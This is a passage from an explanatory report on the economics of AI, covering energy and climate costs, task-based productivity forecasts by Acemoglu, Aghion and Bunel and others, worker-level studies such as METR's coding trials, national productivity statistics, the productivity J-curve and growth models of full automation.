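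Nordhaus gives a good reason to expect the pattern to continue: information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Cowen put a similar problem to Altman. A traveller could use OpenAI's best model to find a hotel and then book it through a cheaper, less capable agent, so OpenAI could not charge much commission. Altman agreed that profit margins on most goods and services would fall dramatically.

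But Nordhaus's figure is an average, and he notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial share of new medicines' value while their patents last. Altman would rather make money from scientific discoveries that only the smartest model can make, and those may be easier to protect than hotel bookings. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he also wants people to buy intelligence "from us on a meter". Two percent is therefore a reasonable guess for AI services that several companies can offer, but probably too low for patented discoveries or for a company that stays far ahead of its rivals.

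### Energy and climate

When Cowen asked Altman what he would need to get more computing power, Altman answered "electrons", meaning electricity. Training models and running agents add to the demand for it, and Altman expects people to want more computing whenever it gets cheaper. Short chatbot replies are not the main reason for the demand. By Altman's figure for the electricity each one uses, a billion a day would take about 14 megawatts, far less than a typical gas-fired power station produces.

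He told Cowen that natural gas would ease the shortage in the short term and fusion and solar power would dominate in the long term. Andreessen considers nuclear fission a "silver bullet" that is already available. But the computer scientist Andrew Chien, quoted by Fortune (2025), doubts that new nuclear plants can supply much power before 2030. He also worries about the fresh water that data centres use for cooling and the toxic waste from chips that companies replace every year or so.

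*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate. It compares a future in which AI has a modest effect, like earlier information technology, with one in which it resembles an industrial revolution.

| | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in income per person by 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
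| Extra warming by 2100 with weak climate policy | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same, with warming limited to 2°C | 11% | 3% |
| The same, with the best carbon tax | 4% | 1% |

On these figures, climate change is a reason to tax carbon but not to give up the growth, since people keep most of the gains even under weak policy. But even the faster scenario is far slower than explosive growth, so the results are a poor guide to how explosive growth would affect the climate.

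Optimists reply that AI will make clean energy cheap. In the industrial-revolution scenario, AI's direct uses would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 90 percent to offset the emissions AI causes. Ye and colleagues consider a cut that large unrealistic. But their model has no separate energy industry and mostly takes progress in clean technology as given, so it cannot show whether AI will help engineers build cheap fusion plants.

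O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that better technology would be enough. They argue that when factories become more efficient, people produce and consume more, so economic growth would probably outweigh any savings. They want caps on resource use, and they want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth. The carbon-tax results suggest that a less drastic policy could deal with much of the climate problem, though a carbon tax doesn't directly limit the use of water or minerals.

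Clean energy has a physical limit too. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply that level by 1,000. If he means the American level, about 9 kilowatts per person, the total for eight billion people would equal more than half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat and make the planet far too hot to live on, even if every power station ran on fusion.

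## Forecasting productivity gains from the tasks AI can do

Physical limits like that one matter only if growth becomes extremely fast. Most economists expect much slower growth, and many of them forecast AI's effect by treating the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's question, reviewing a contract or fixing a boiler. They estimate how many of the tasks AI will do and how much money it will save on each.

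### Hulten's theorem

The method uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of all spending and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2 percent less labour and capital. People can use what they saved to make other things, so output rises by about 0.2 percent.

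A forecaster does not need to know which jobs the bookkeepers freed up by AI move to, because moving a few of them hardly changes total output. In a competitive economy, firms have already put workers and machines where they are worth most, so one more worker adds about the same value in one job as in another.

Large improvements are different because they change the shares of spending. In the earlier example of apps and piano lessons, the first tenfold improvement cut the share spent on apps from 50 to 9 percent. A forecaster who kept using the old share would expect a second tenfold improvement to save 45 percent of costs, when it would save only about 8 percent. When people can easily substitute the cheaper product for other things, using the old share instead underestimates the value of further improvements, because people spend a growing share of their income on that product.

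The formula's error is small for moderate gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes a case in which AI does 12 percent of people's present work by 2030 and makes it 36 percent cheaper. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, and the paper's full model gives 2.9 percent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

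Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the United States over ten years. Nobody can look up the share of GDP that AI will affect or the average saving, so he built each from two other numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists all four:

1. Tasks that AI could speed up make up 20 percent of GDP. This comes from a 2023 study that rated which tasks a language model could make much quicker.
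2. Firms will find AI profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, the share in a study of computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
3. AI will cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent. This is the average of a 40 percent gain in one study of professionals and a 14 percent gain in a customer service department.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6 percent of GDP, and the last two to an average saving of 14.4 percent. Multiplying these results gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy of $32 trillion, the full gain is worth about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade. His first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 57 percent.

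### Aghion and Bunel's inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain about ten times as large as his. The last column of the table gives Acemoglu's result with only that row's input changed to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
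| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Ten-year TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of GDP exposed to AI makes the most difference, and Aghion and Bunel's evidence for it is their weakest. Their 60 percent figure comes from a study of the abilities jobs require, not the tasks workers do. The study did not measure shares of GDP, so they had to assume the GDP share would be similar.

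The case for a higher forecast is stronger on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent is the share of exposed tasks for which using AI would be profitable at the computing costs of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall 22 percent a year. At that rate, the share would rise to about half within ten years. If costs fell 50 percent a year, it would rise to 80 percent.

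Aghion and Bunel's estimate of labour cost savings includes a study in which programmers' productivity rose 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also treat a 40 percent gain in productivity as a 40 percent cut in cost, but producing 1.4 times as much per hour lowers the labour cost of each unit by only 29 percent. With 29 percent instead of 40, their ten-year gain would be 4.9 percent.

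"AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?" (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's task-based formula to estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, with a central estimate of 0.68. The formula is therefore too imprecise to show whether the effect would be negligible or large enough to double recent TFP growth.

### An illustration with inputs for 2026

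Both papers used studies of AI from 2023 or early 2024. The calculation below illustrates the formula with more recent inputs from Korinek and colleagues and is not a forecast.

- By mid-2026, AI affected about 14 percent of the work people do. This estimate comes from how workers use Anthropic's Claude.
- People used AI in about 10 percent of cases on those tasks, as if it helped with one contract review in ten.
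- AI lowered the cost in each case by 26 to 36 percent, which is 0.30 to 0.45 in the logarithms that economists use for large changes.
- Labour receives 60 percent of income.

0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) × 0.60 = 0.0025 to 0.0038

On these numbers, AI had raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.38 percent since 2024. In about two years, it had produced roughly 40 to 60 percent of the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade. If firms used the same AI in half of cases instead of a tenth, the gain would be 1.3 to 1.9 percent.

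The 10 percent figure is partly a guess. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but a firm that uses AI does not use it for everything, so Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure. The figures for cost savings come from trials and leading firms, and ordinary firms may save less. The illustration makes Acemoglu's forecast look low but does not refute it.

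### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Economists at the OECD have made several forecasts with the task-based method. In 2025 they estimated that AI would add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity?* (2025). *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) makes separate projections for 65 American industries and has a higher maximum. It finds the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. Baumol's cost disease reduces the total only slightly.

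Countries will probably gain different amounts. The brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gives lower figures for Italy and Japan than for the United States and Britain, which have larger finance and information technology sectors and are likely to adopt AI more widely. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London also expects a smaller gain in Europe. He bases his estimates, which the research institute MS2Discovery published in its notice of a 2026 talk, on past investment in software and data instead of a list of tasks.

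AI companies have made forecasts too. For Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each piece of work would have taken a professional without AI. Its estimates averaged about 90 minutes, and it put the time saved at 80 percent. The forecast assumes that the whole economy adopts AI over ten years but that AI does not improve. It also leaves out the time people spend checking the work after the conversation ends. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic later lowered its forecast, first to account for tasks Claude failed and then for parts of a job that AI cannot speed up.

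| Source | What grows faster | Extra percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | US TFP | Up to 0.9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios to 2030 | US TFP | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 |
| OECD figures for the G7 | Labour productivity in the US and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| The same | Labour productivity in Italy and Japan | 0.2 to 0.8 |
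| Haskel | Labour productivity | Up to 1 in the US, about 0.3 in Europe |
| Anthropic, first estimate | US labour productivity | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | US labour productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, allowing for bottlenecks too | US labour productivity | 0.6 to 0.8 |

Forecasts of labour productivity look larger than forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP) partly because they include the effect of added equipment. When AI makes a business more productive, the owner usually buys more equipment, which raises output per hour further. Anthropic's first estimate of 1.8 points of labour productivity corresponds to only about 1.1 points of TFP.

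Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the middle one, GDP in 2030 is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers about AI's abilities and use produce a similar figure when entered into the model.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the public. The median person in each group expected American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The paper also cites a much lower projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.

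### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only tasks that people already do, so it misses new goods, such as the first cure for a disease. It also misses what firms gain by reorganising. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines in rows along a central rotating shaft. In the 1910s, manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build assembly lines. A task-based forecast made in 1890 would have included the savings from turning the shaft with electricity, but not the gains from the new layout.

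To allow for such changes, Aghion and Bunel also make a forecast from history. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, as electricity spread. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent as computers and the internet spread after 1995. In both cases, growth later slowed again. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 1.3 or 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. This method includes the gains from reorganisation and some of the value of new goods, but the forecaster has to assume that AI is about as important as electricity or computers.

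AI could also speed up research, which Aghion and Bunel think would raise growth permanently. They do not estimate the effect, partly because new ideas need testing. GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials, can produce candidates far faster than laboratories can check them. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but even in their most extreme scenario, the added research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because it takes decades to pay off and is held back by physical laboratory work. They call this estimate a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Models that include those feedbacks can produce double-digit growth.

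The forecasts leave out some factors that would reduce the gains. A few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and Aghion and Bunel fear that these companies will keep out innovative rivals. The formula also counts it as a gain when AI lowers the cost of harmful activities, such as misleading advertising. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model.

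### Acemoglu's caution and the replies

Acemoglu thinks that even his low figure may be too high, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A model can learn to draft a standard letter from millions of examples, but nobody has a set of correct answers for whether a baker should open a second shop, which depends on location, staff and financing. Allowing for such tasks lowers his forecast to about 0.55 percent over ten years. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was still giving that number in June 2026.

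Anthropic's later research partly supports him, since allowing for failed tasks removed at least a third of the forecast gain. But Anthropic also estimated that on Claude.ai, where people can correct the model as they go, the success rate would stay above 50 percent for tasks of up to about 19 hours. A person working with AI may therefore finish difficult work that AI would get wrong alone.

Acemoglu also expects adoption to be slow. In April 2026 he rejected Altman's and Amodei's predictions of widespread automation within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). The history of electricity supports his view, since factories took about thirty years to benefit. Aghion and Bunel accept the comparison but start counting in the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so by their count the gains are due now. Counting from the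 release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the first gains were already appearing in national statistics.

In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that many other academic economists expect far larger effects. The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that most economists' forecasts also fall far short of the boldest predictions. Economists who were asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 forecast GDP growth of only 3.5 percent a year. The researchers found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so more capable models alone are unlikely to settle the argument.

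## What AI has done to output, productivity and wealth so far

Measurements of AI's effects so far are better evidence than forecasts, and many are now available. In most studies of individual workers, AI makes them noticeably faster at some of their tasks. National productivity statistics have hardly changed, even though companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

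### Studies of workers

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. Productivity rose about 15 percent on average, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports a 34 percent rise for novices. The assistant seems to have spread the methods of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. The data are old, however. AI Native Landscape's *Generative AI at Work* dates them to 2020–2022, the GPT-3 era, and recommends citing the study for how the gains arose, not for their size.

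*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where support agents with AI replied faster and customers had to type less. But the agents did not resolve customers' problems any better, and the tool disrupted the work of the best agents. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that supports the finding that AI helps weaker workers most. AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education, though a gap remained when they later worked without it.

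Programmers are the most studied group. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Some developers got an assistant that suggested the next lines of code, and those who used it completed about 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

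METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, mainly a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported these results:

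| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI helps most with such tasks, so the trial missed many of the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It now believes that AI speeds developers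 up, so its earlier finding of a 19 percent slowdown is out of date. As the tools improve, fewer people are willing to work without them, which makes this kind of trial harder to run.

METR has also tried cheaper methods. In one study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person, and METR treats them as a rough upper limit on the real gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. METR's own employees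 reported the smallest gains. They may have been more careful in their answers, since the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

The largest study of tools from 2026 is observational. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April, as the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that can write and run code by themselves. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24 percent more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a project) than they otherwise would have, by the study's estimate. The gain lasted all four months and came on top of any gain from the older AI tools the engineers already had. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who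 did may have been about to get more done anyway. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean better software, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it owns GitHub.

Some of the time agents save may be lost later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students had to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored much lower on questions about their own code, and did not do much better than the others when everyone had to extend the game without the agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model, but a better one could give users even less reason to read its code.

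Together, the studies make it very likely that AI raises output on many programming and customer support tasks. The size of the gain with current tools is uncertain, and none of these studies measures a whole firm's profits or total output.

### National productivity statistics

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and American labour productivity has grown faster since that year than it did in the 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far. They think the pickup came mostly from causes already at work before generative AI spread, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

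Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the recent pickup in U.S. productivity growth. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the overall change. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* offers another explanation for the recent growth. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their departure raises the national average even if the remaining workers produce no more per hour than before.

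SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, however, cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which each additional percentage point of working time an industry saved with AI was associated with productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above the industry's earlier trend. Saving 1 percent of working time could hardly cause that much growth directly, so AI may be spreading fastest in industries that were already improving for other reasons. The correlation is 0.32, so differences in time saved account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The St. Louis economists do not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

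Most of the analysis in the Fed staff paper dates from June 2026. Newer figures show that US productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, slightly less than its average since 1947. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster. On 5 November the government reported an annual rate of 3.6 percent, compared with the 2.8 percent forecasters had expected, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary widely, and statisticians revise them. Newsroom America reported 1.4 percent for the second quarter in August, and by November the figure was 2.1 percent, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) shows. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

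Growth has been ordinary, but it might have been slower without AI. The earlier calculation with inputs from Korinek and colleagues gave a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent over about two years, which is too small to notice in these statistics.

In a survey of executives described by the newsletter TBPN Digest (2026), 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity, even though about 70 percent used it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year. That is close to the middle of the economists' forecasts and far below explosive growth.

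### Investment, revenue and the value to users

AI has had a much more visible effect on investment. According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Fed staff paper, companies planned more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. If projects go ahead at a moderate pace, investment related to data centres will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of GDP.

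This spending raises GDP as soon as builders and suppliers do the work, whether or not the data centres later prove useful. But about half of it goes on imports, mostly computing equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Construction could also fall behind the plans. Some gas turbines for power stations now take more than five years to arrive instead of two, and some local governments have restricted data centres because of the electricity and water they need.

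For now, the AI boom is making some goods more expensive. Prices in a category that covers video, audio and computing equipment rose almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for the previous three years. Memory chips and data storage have become scarcer, and software companies may be charging customers for new AI features. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook warned that AI investment was also pushing up the cost of construction labour, electricity and water. Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, and by that measure this part of the economy has temporarily become less abundant.

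The leading laboratories are growing very quickly. According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Their costs are also high, because training a single leading model can use tens of thousands of linked processors, and the laboratories need more computing capacity for research and for serving customers. They build some of this capacity and buy or lease the rest from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. 金融界 reports that Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies to raise their capital spending from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, so the cloud companies are counting on much more demand.

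The laboratories' growing revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth paying for, but not how much AI adds to the economy. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI subscriptions and produces no more than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls by the same amount. In June, Axios reported that companies and investors had begun to question publicly whether AI was producing enough to justify its costs.

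Other users get far more value than they pay for. GDP leaves out this consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. METR's survey gives a rough idea of how large it could be. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. If we take that answer literally, a programmer who earns $10,000 a month and pays $200 for AI would have a surplus of $2,700.

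METR rightly considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, a language model estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than they earned. Employees may also value the tools for making their jobs easier, while their employers get most of the extra output. The respondents were technical workers, many of them heavy users of AI, so multiplying the figure by the whole workforce would be misleading. Still, the survey suggests that AI is worth many times its price to some people.

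### Why large gains can disappear in the total

Few people use AI intensively. The Economist cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but according to 金融界 only about 10 percent use it at work every day. If these daily users save a tenth of their working time and nobody else saves any, the country saves 1 percent of its working time. If all of that time goes into extra output, and the gain took four years to build up, AI has added 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The revision to the data for a single quarter of 2026 changed the annual growth figure by almost as much.

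Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau finds that about 20 percent do, while others put the share at 58 to 78 percent. Some of the difference comes from how the questions are worded and whether a survey gives large firms more weight. The Census Bureau also broadened its definition of AI use in late 2025. TechInformed reports that the bureau's old series had reached about 10 percent, while the new one averaged about 18 percent at the end of the year, so part of the apparent jump comes from the change in the question. The new series shows adoption of 33 percent in professional services and 30 percent in finance. Firms that use AI often confine it to a few departments, such as marketing or IT, and relatively few use it in research and development.

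Adoption may speed up because people copy their coworkers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers in groups that shared the same manager two levels up. When more than a quarter of a group used the new coding agent, the odds that another member would try it were about three times as high as when nobody in the group did.

AI also does too few kinds of work to raise GDP much. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* estimates that software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, unless the software made other industries more productive. The same limit applies within a single job, by the same reasoning as in the task-based formula. If a programmer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI halves that, the saving is 15 percent of the week. If the programmer spends a third of the saved time checking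 the AI's code, only 10 percent is left. The firm gains even less if finished code has to wait for a security review.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, describes a six-month trial with 6,000 office workers, half of whom got AI in the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 25 percent. But AI mainly changed what people could change by themselves, and had little effect on habits that required colleagues to change too. For example, one person cannot replace a weekly meeting with a written summary unless everyone agrees.

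### The productivity J-curve

Changing how a whole firm works takes time and money. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that such changes can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern they named the productivity J-curve. Take the bakery that makes 200 loaves in ten hours:

1. The bakers spend one hour in every ten learning to use an AI system that predicts demand, and changing their schedule to fit it. They now make 180 loaves in ten hours of paid work, so measured productivity falls from 20 loaves an hour to 18.
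2. The bakery has gained something for the lost loaves, namely a better way of working. But nobody sells that know-how, so statisticians generally do not count it as output.
3. When the new schedule is running well, the bakery makes 240 loaves in ten hours. Measured productivity rises to 24.

A graph of the bakery's productivity would dip and then climb, roughly in the shape of a J. During the dip, the statistics understate what the bakers achieve. Later they can overstate it, because they count the improvement as a gain from new technology and omit what the bakery invested in know-how.

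There is good reason to think something like this is happening with AI. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports that most businesses using AI are still experimenting and that some have abandoned their trials. It predicts that firms will need retraining, new management practices and costly experiments before they get the full benefit. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity in factories. But a forecast of gains in a few more years cannot be proved wrong if the date can always be pushed back. Failed technologies also cost money at first, and most of the bakery's dip would look the same if the AI system were useless.

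### How to tell a delay from a small effect

If AI's effect on productivity is moderate, national figures will take years to show it. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it would take about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that AI had added half a point a year. A boost of three points would be clear in a year or so. The current figures are therefore strong evidence against very large gains today, but they are too noisy to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year from a forecast of half a point.

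More detailed data could give an answer sooner. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, suggests watching whether productivity grows faster in industries more exposed to AI than in others, and whether heavy investment leads to productivity gains. The Economist recommends tracking how many people use AI, how intensively, and how much it improves each task.

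| What to measure | If the gains are only delayed | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use of AI at work | Productivity speeds up after daily use spreads | Daily use spreads and productivity hardly changes |
| Industries more and less exposed to AI | The gap widens faster than it did before AI | The gap follows its old trend |
| Firms that reorganised early | They pull ahead of similar firms | They gain no lasting lead |
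| Spending on training and reorganisation | It is high now, and output rises later | It is low, or output never rises |
| Long trials that include checking and later repairs | Most of the time saved remains | Much of the time saved disappears |

Data on firms that reorganised early would be the most useful, because those firms should reach the rising part of the curve years before the country does. Researchers would have to compare them with firms that were growing equally fast before they adopted AI, since successful firms may also be the first to try new tools. Comparisons between industries that are more and less exposed to AI have the same problem. Soto and colleagues found in July 2026 that productivity was growing faster in information, finance and professional services than in industries such as construction and hospitality, but this was already true before generative AI.

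## Whether automation could make the economy grow many times faster

So far AI has mostly helped people do their jobs faster. Explosive growth, meaning 20 to 30 percent a year or more, would need something closer to full automation, in which machines can do every task in the economy more cheaply than people. Economists have two reasons for thinking full automation could lead to such growth. The economy could grow just by building more machines if they replaced workers, and the machines would keep getting better if they also replaced researchers.

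### Machines that replace workers

Economists often describe output with this formula:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology, which statisticians measure as TFP. The exponent *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, about 0.4 in the United States. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 32 percent, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. Ten times as much capital would produce only 2.5 times as much output. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven and very little from a twentieth. The owner still has to maintain and replace all twenty, so upkeep eventually uses up the whole investment budget and growth stops, unless technology improves.

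Now suppose robots can do everything the bakers do. The owner can buy bakers as well as ovens, and twice as much of both makes twice as much bread. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = A × K, where *K* now includes the machines that replaced people. The economy then grows at this rate:

growth = s × A − d

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is how much a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Growth can continue as long as people reinvest, even without new ideas.

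But growth will not necessarily be fast. Rich countries have roughly $3 of capital for every dollar of annual output. If that ratio stayed the same, an economy that reinvested a quarter of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital each year would grow 3.3 percent a year. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, it would grow 20 percent. Explosive growth therefore requires capable machines that are also cheap relative to what they produce.

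In Erdil and Besiroglu's model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), the economy grows more than 30 percent a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that is saved. At a savings rate of 20 percent, the threshold is about $15,000. They assumed that the brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, and enough chips to match that also cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time.

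Those rough numbers are only just enough to produce explosive growth. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing power, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced for explosive growth to happen. The price covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. The model also assumes that equipment wears out at much less than 30 percent a year, but a chip that lasts five years loses 20 percent of its life each year. However, Erdil and Besiroglu pessimistically assumed that chips would never get cheaper. They also found that taking a few years to put investment to use lowers the growth rate only slightly.

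### Machines that do research

Every bakery can use the same recipe at once, though each needs its own oven. An economy with twice as many people and machines can therefore more than double its output, because it also has more people developing ideas that every business can use.

Economists describe this with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to the number of researchers and the ideas they already have. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a version that the Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

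yearly increase in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

*R* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. Countries have kept technology growing by employing more and more researchers, which they cannot do forever if the population stops growing.

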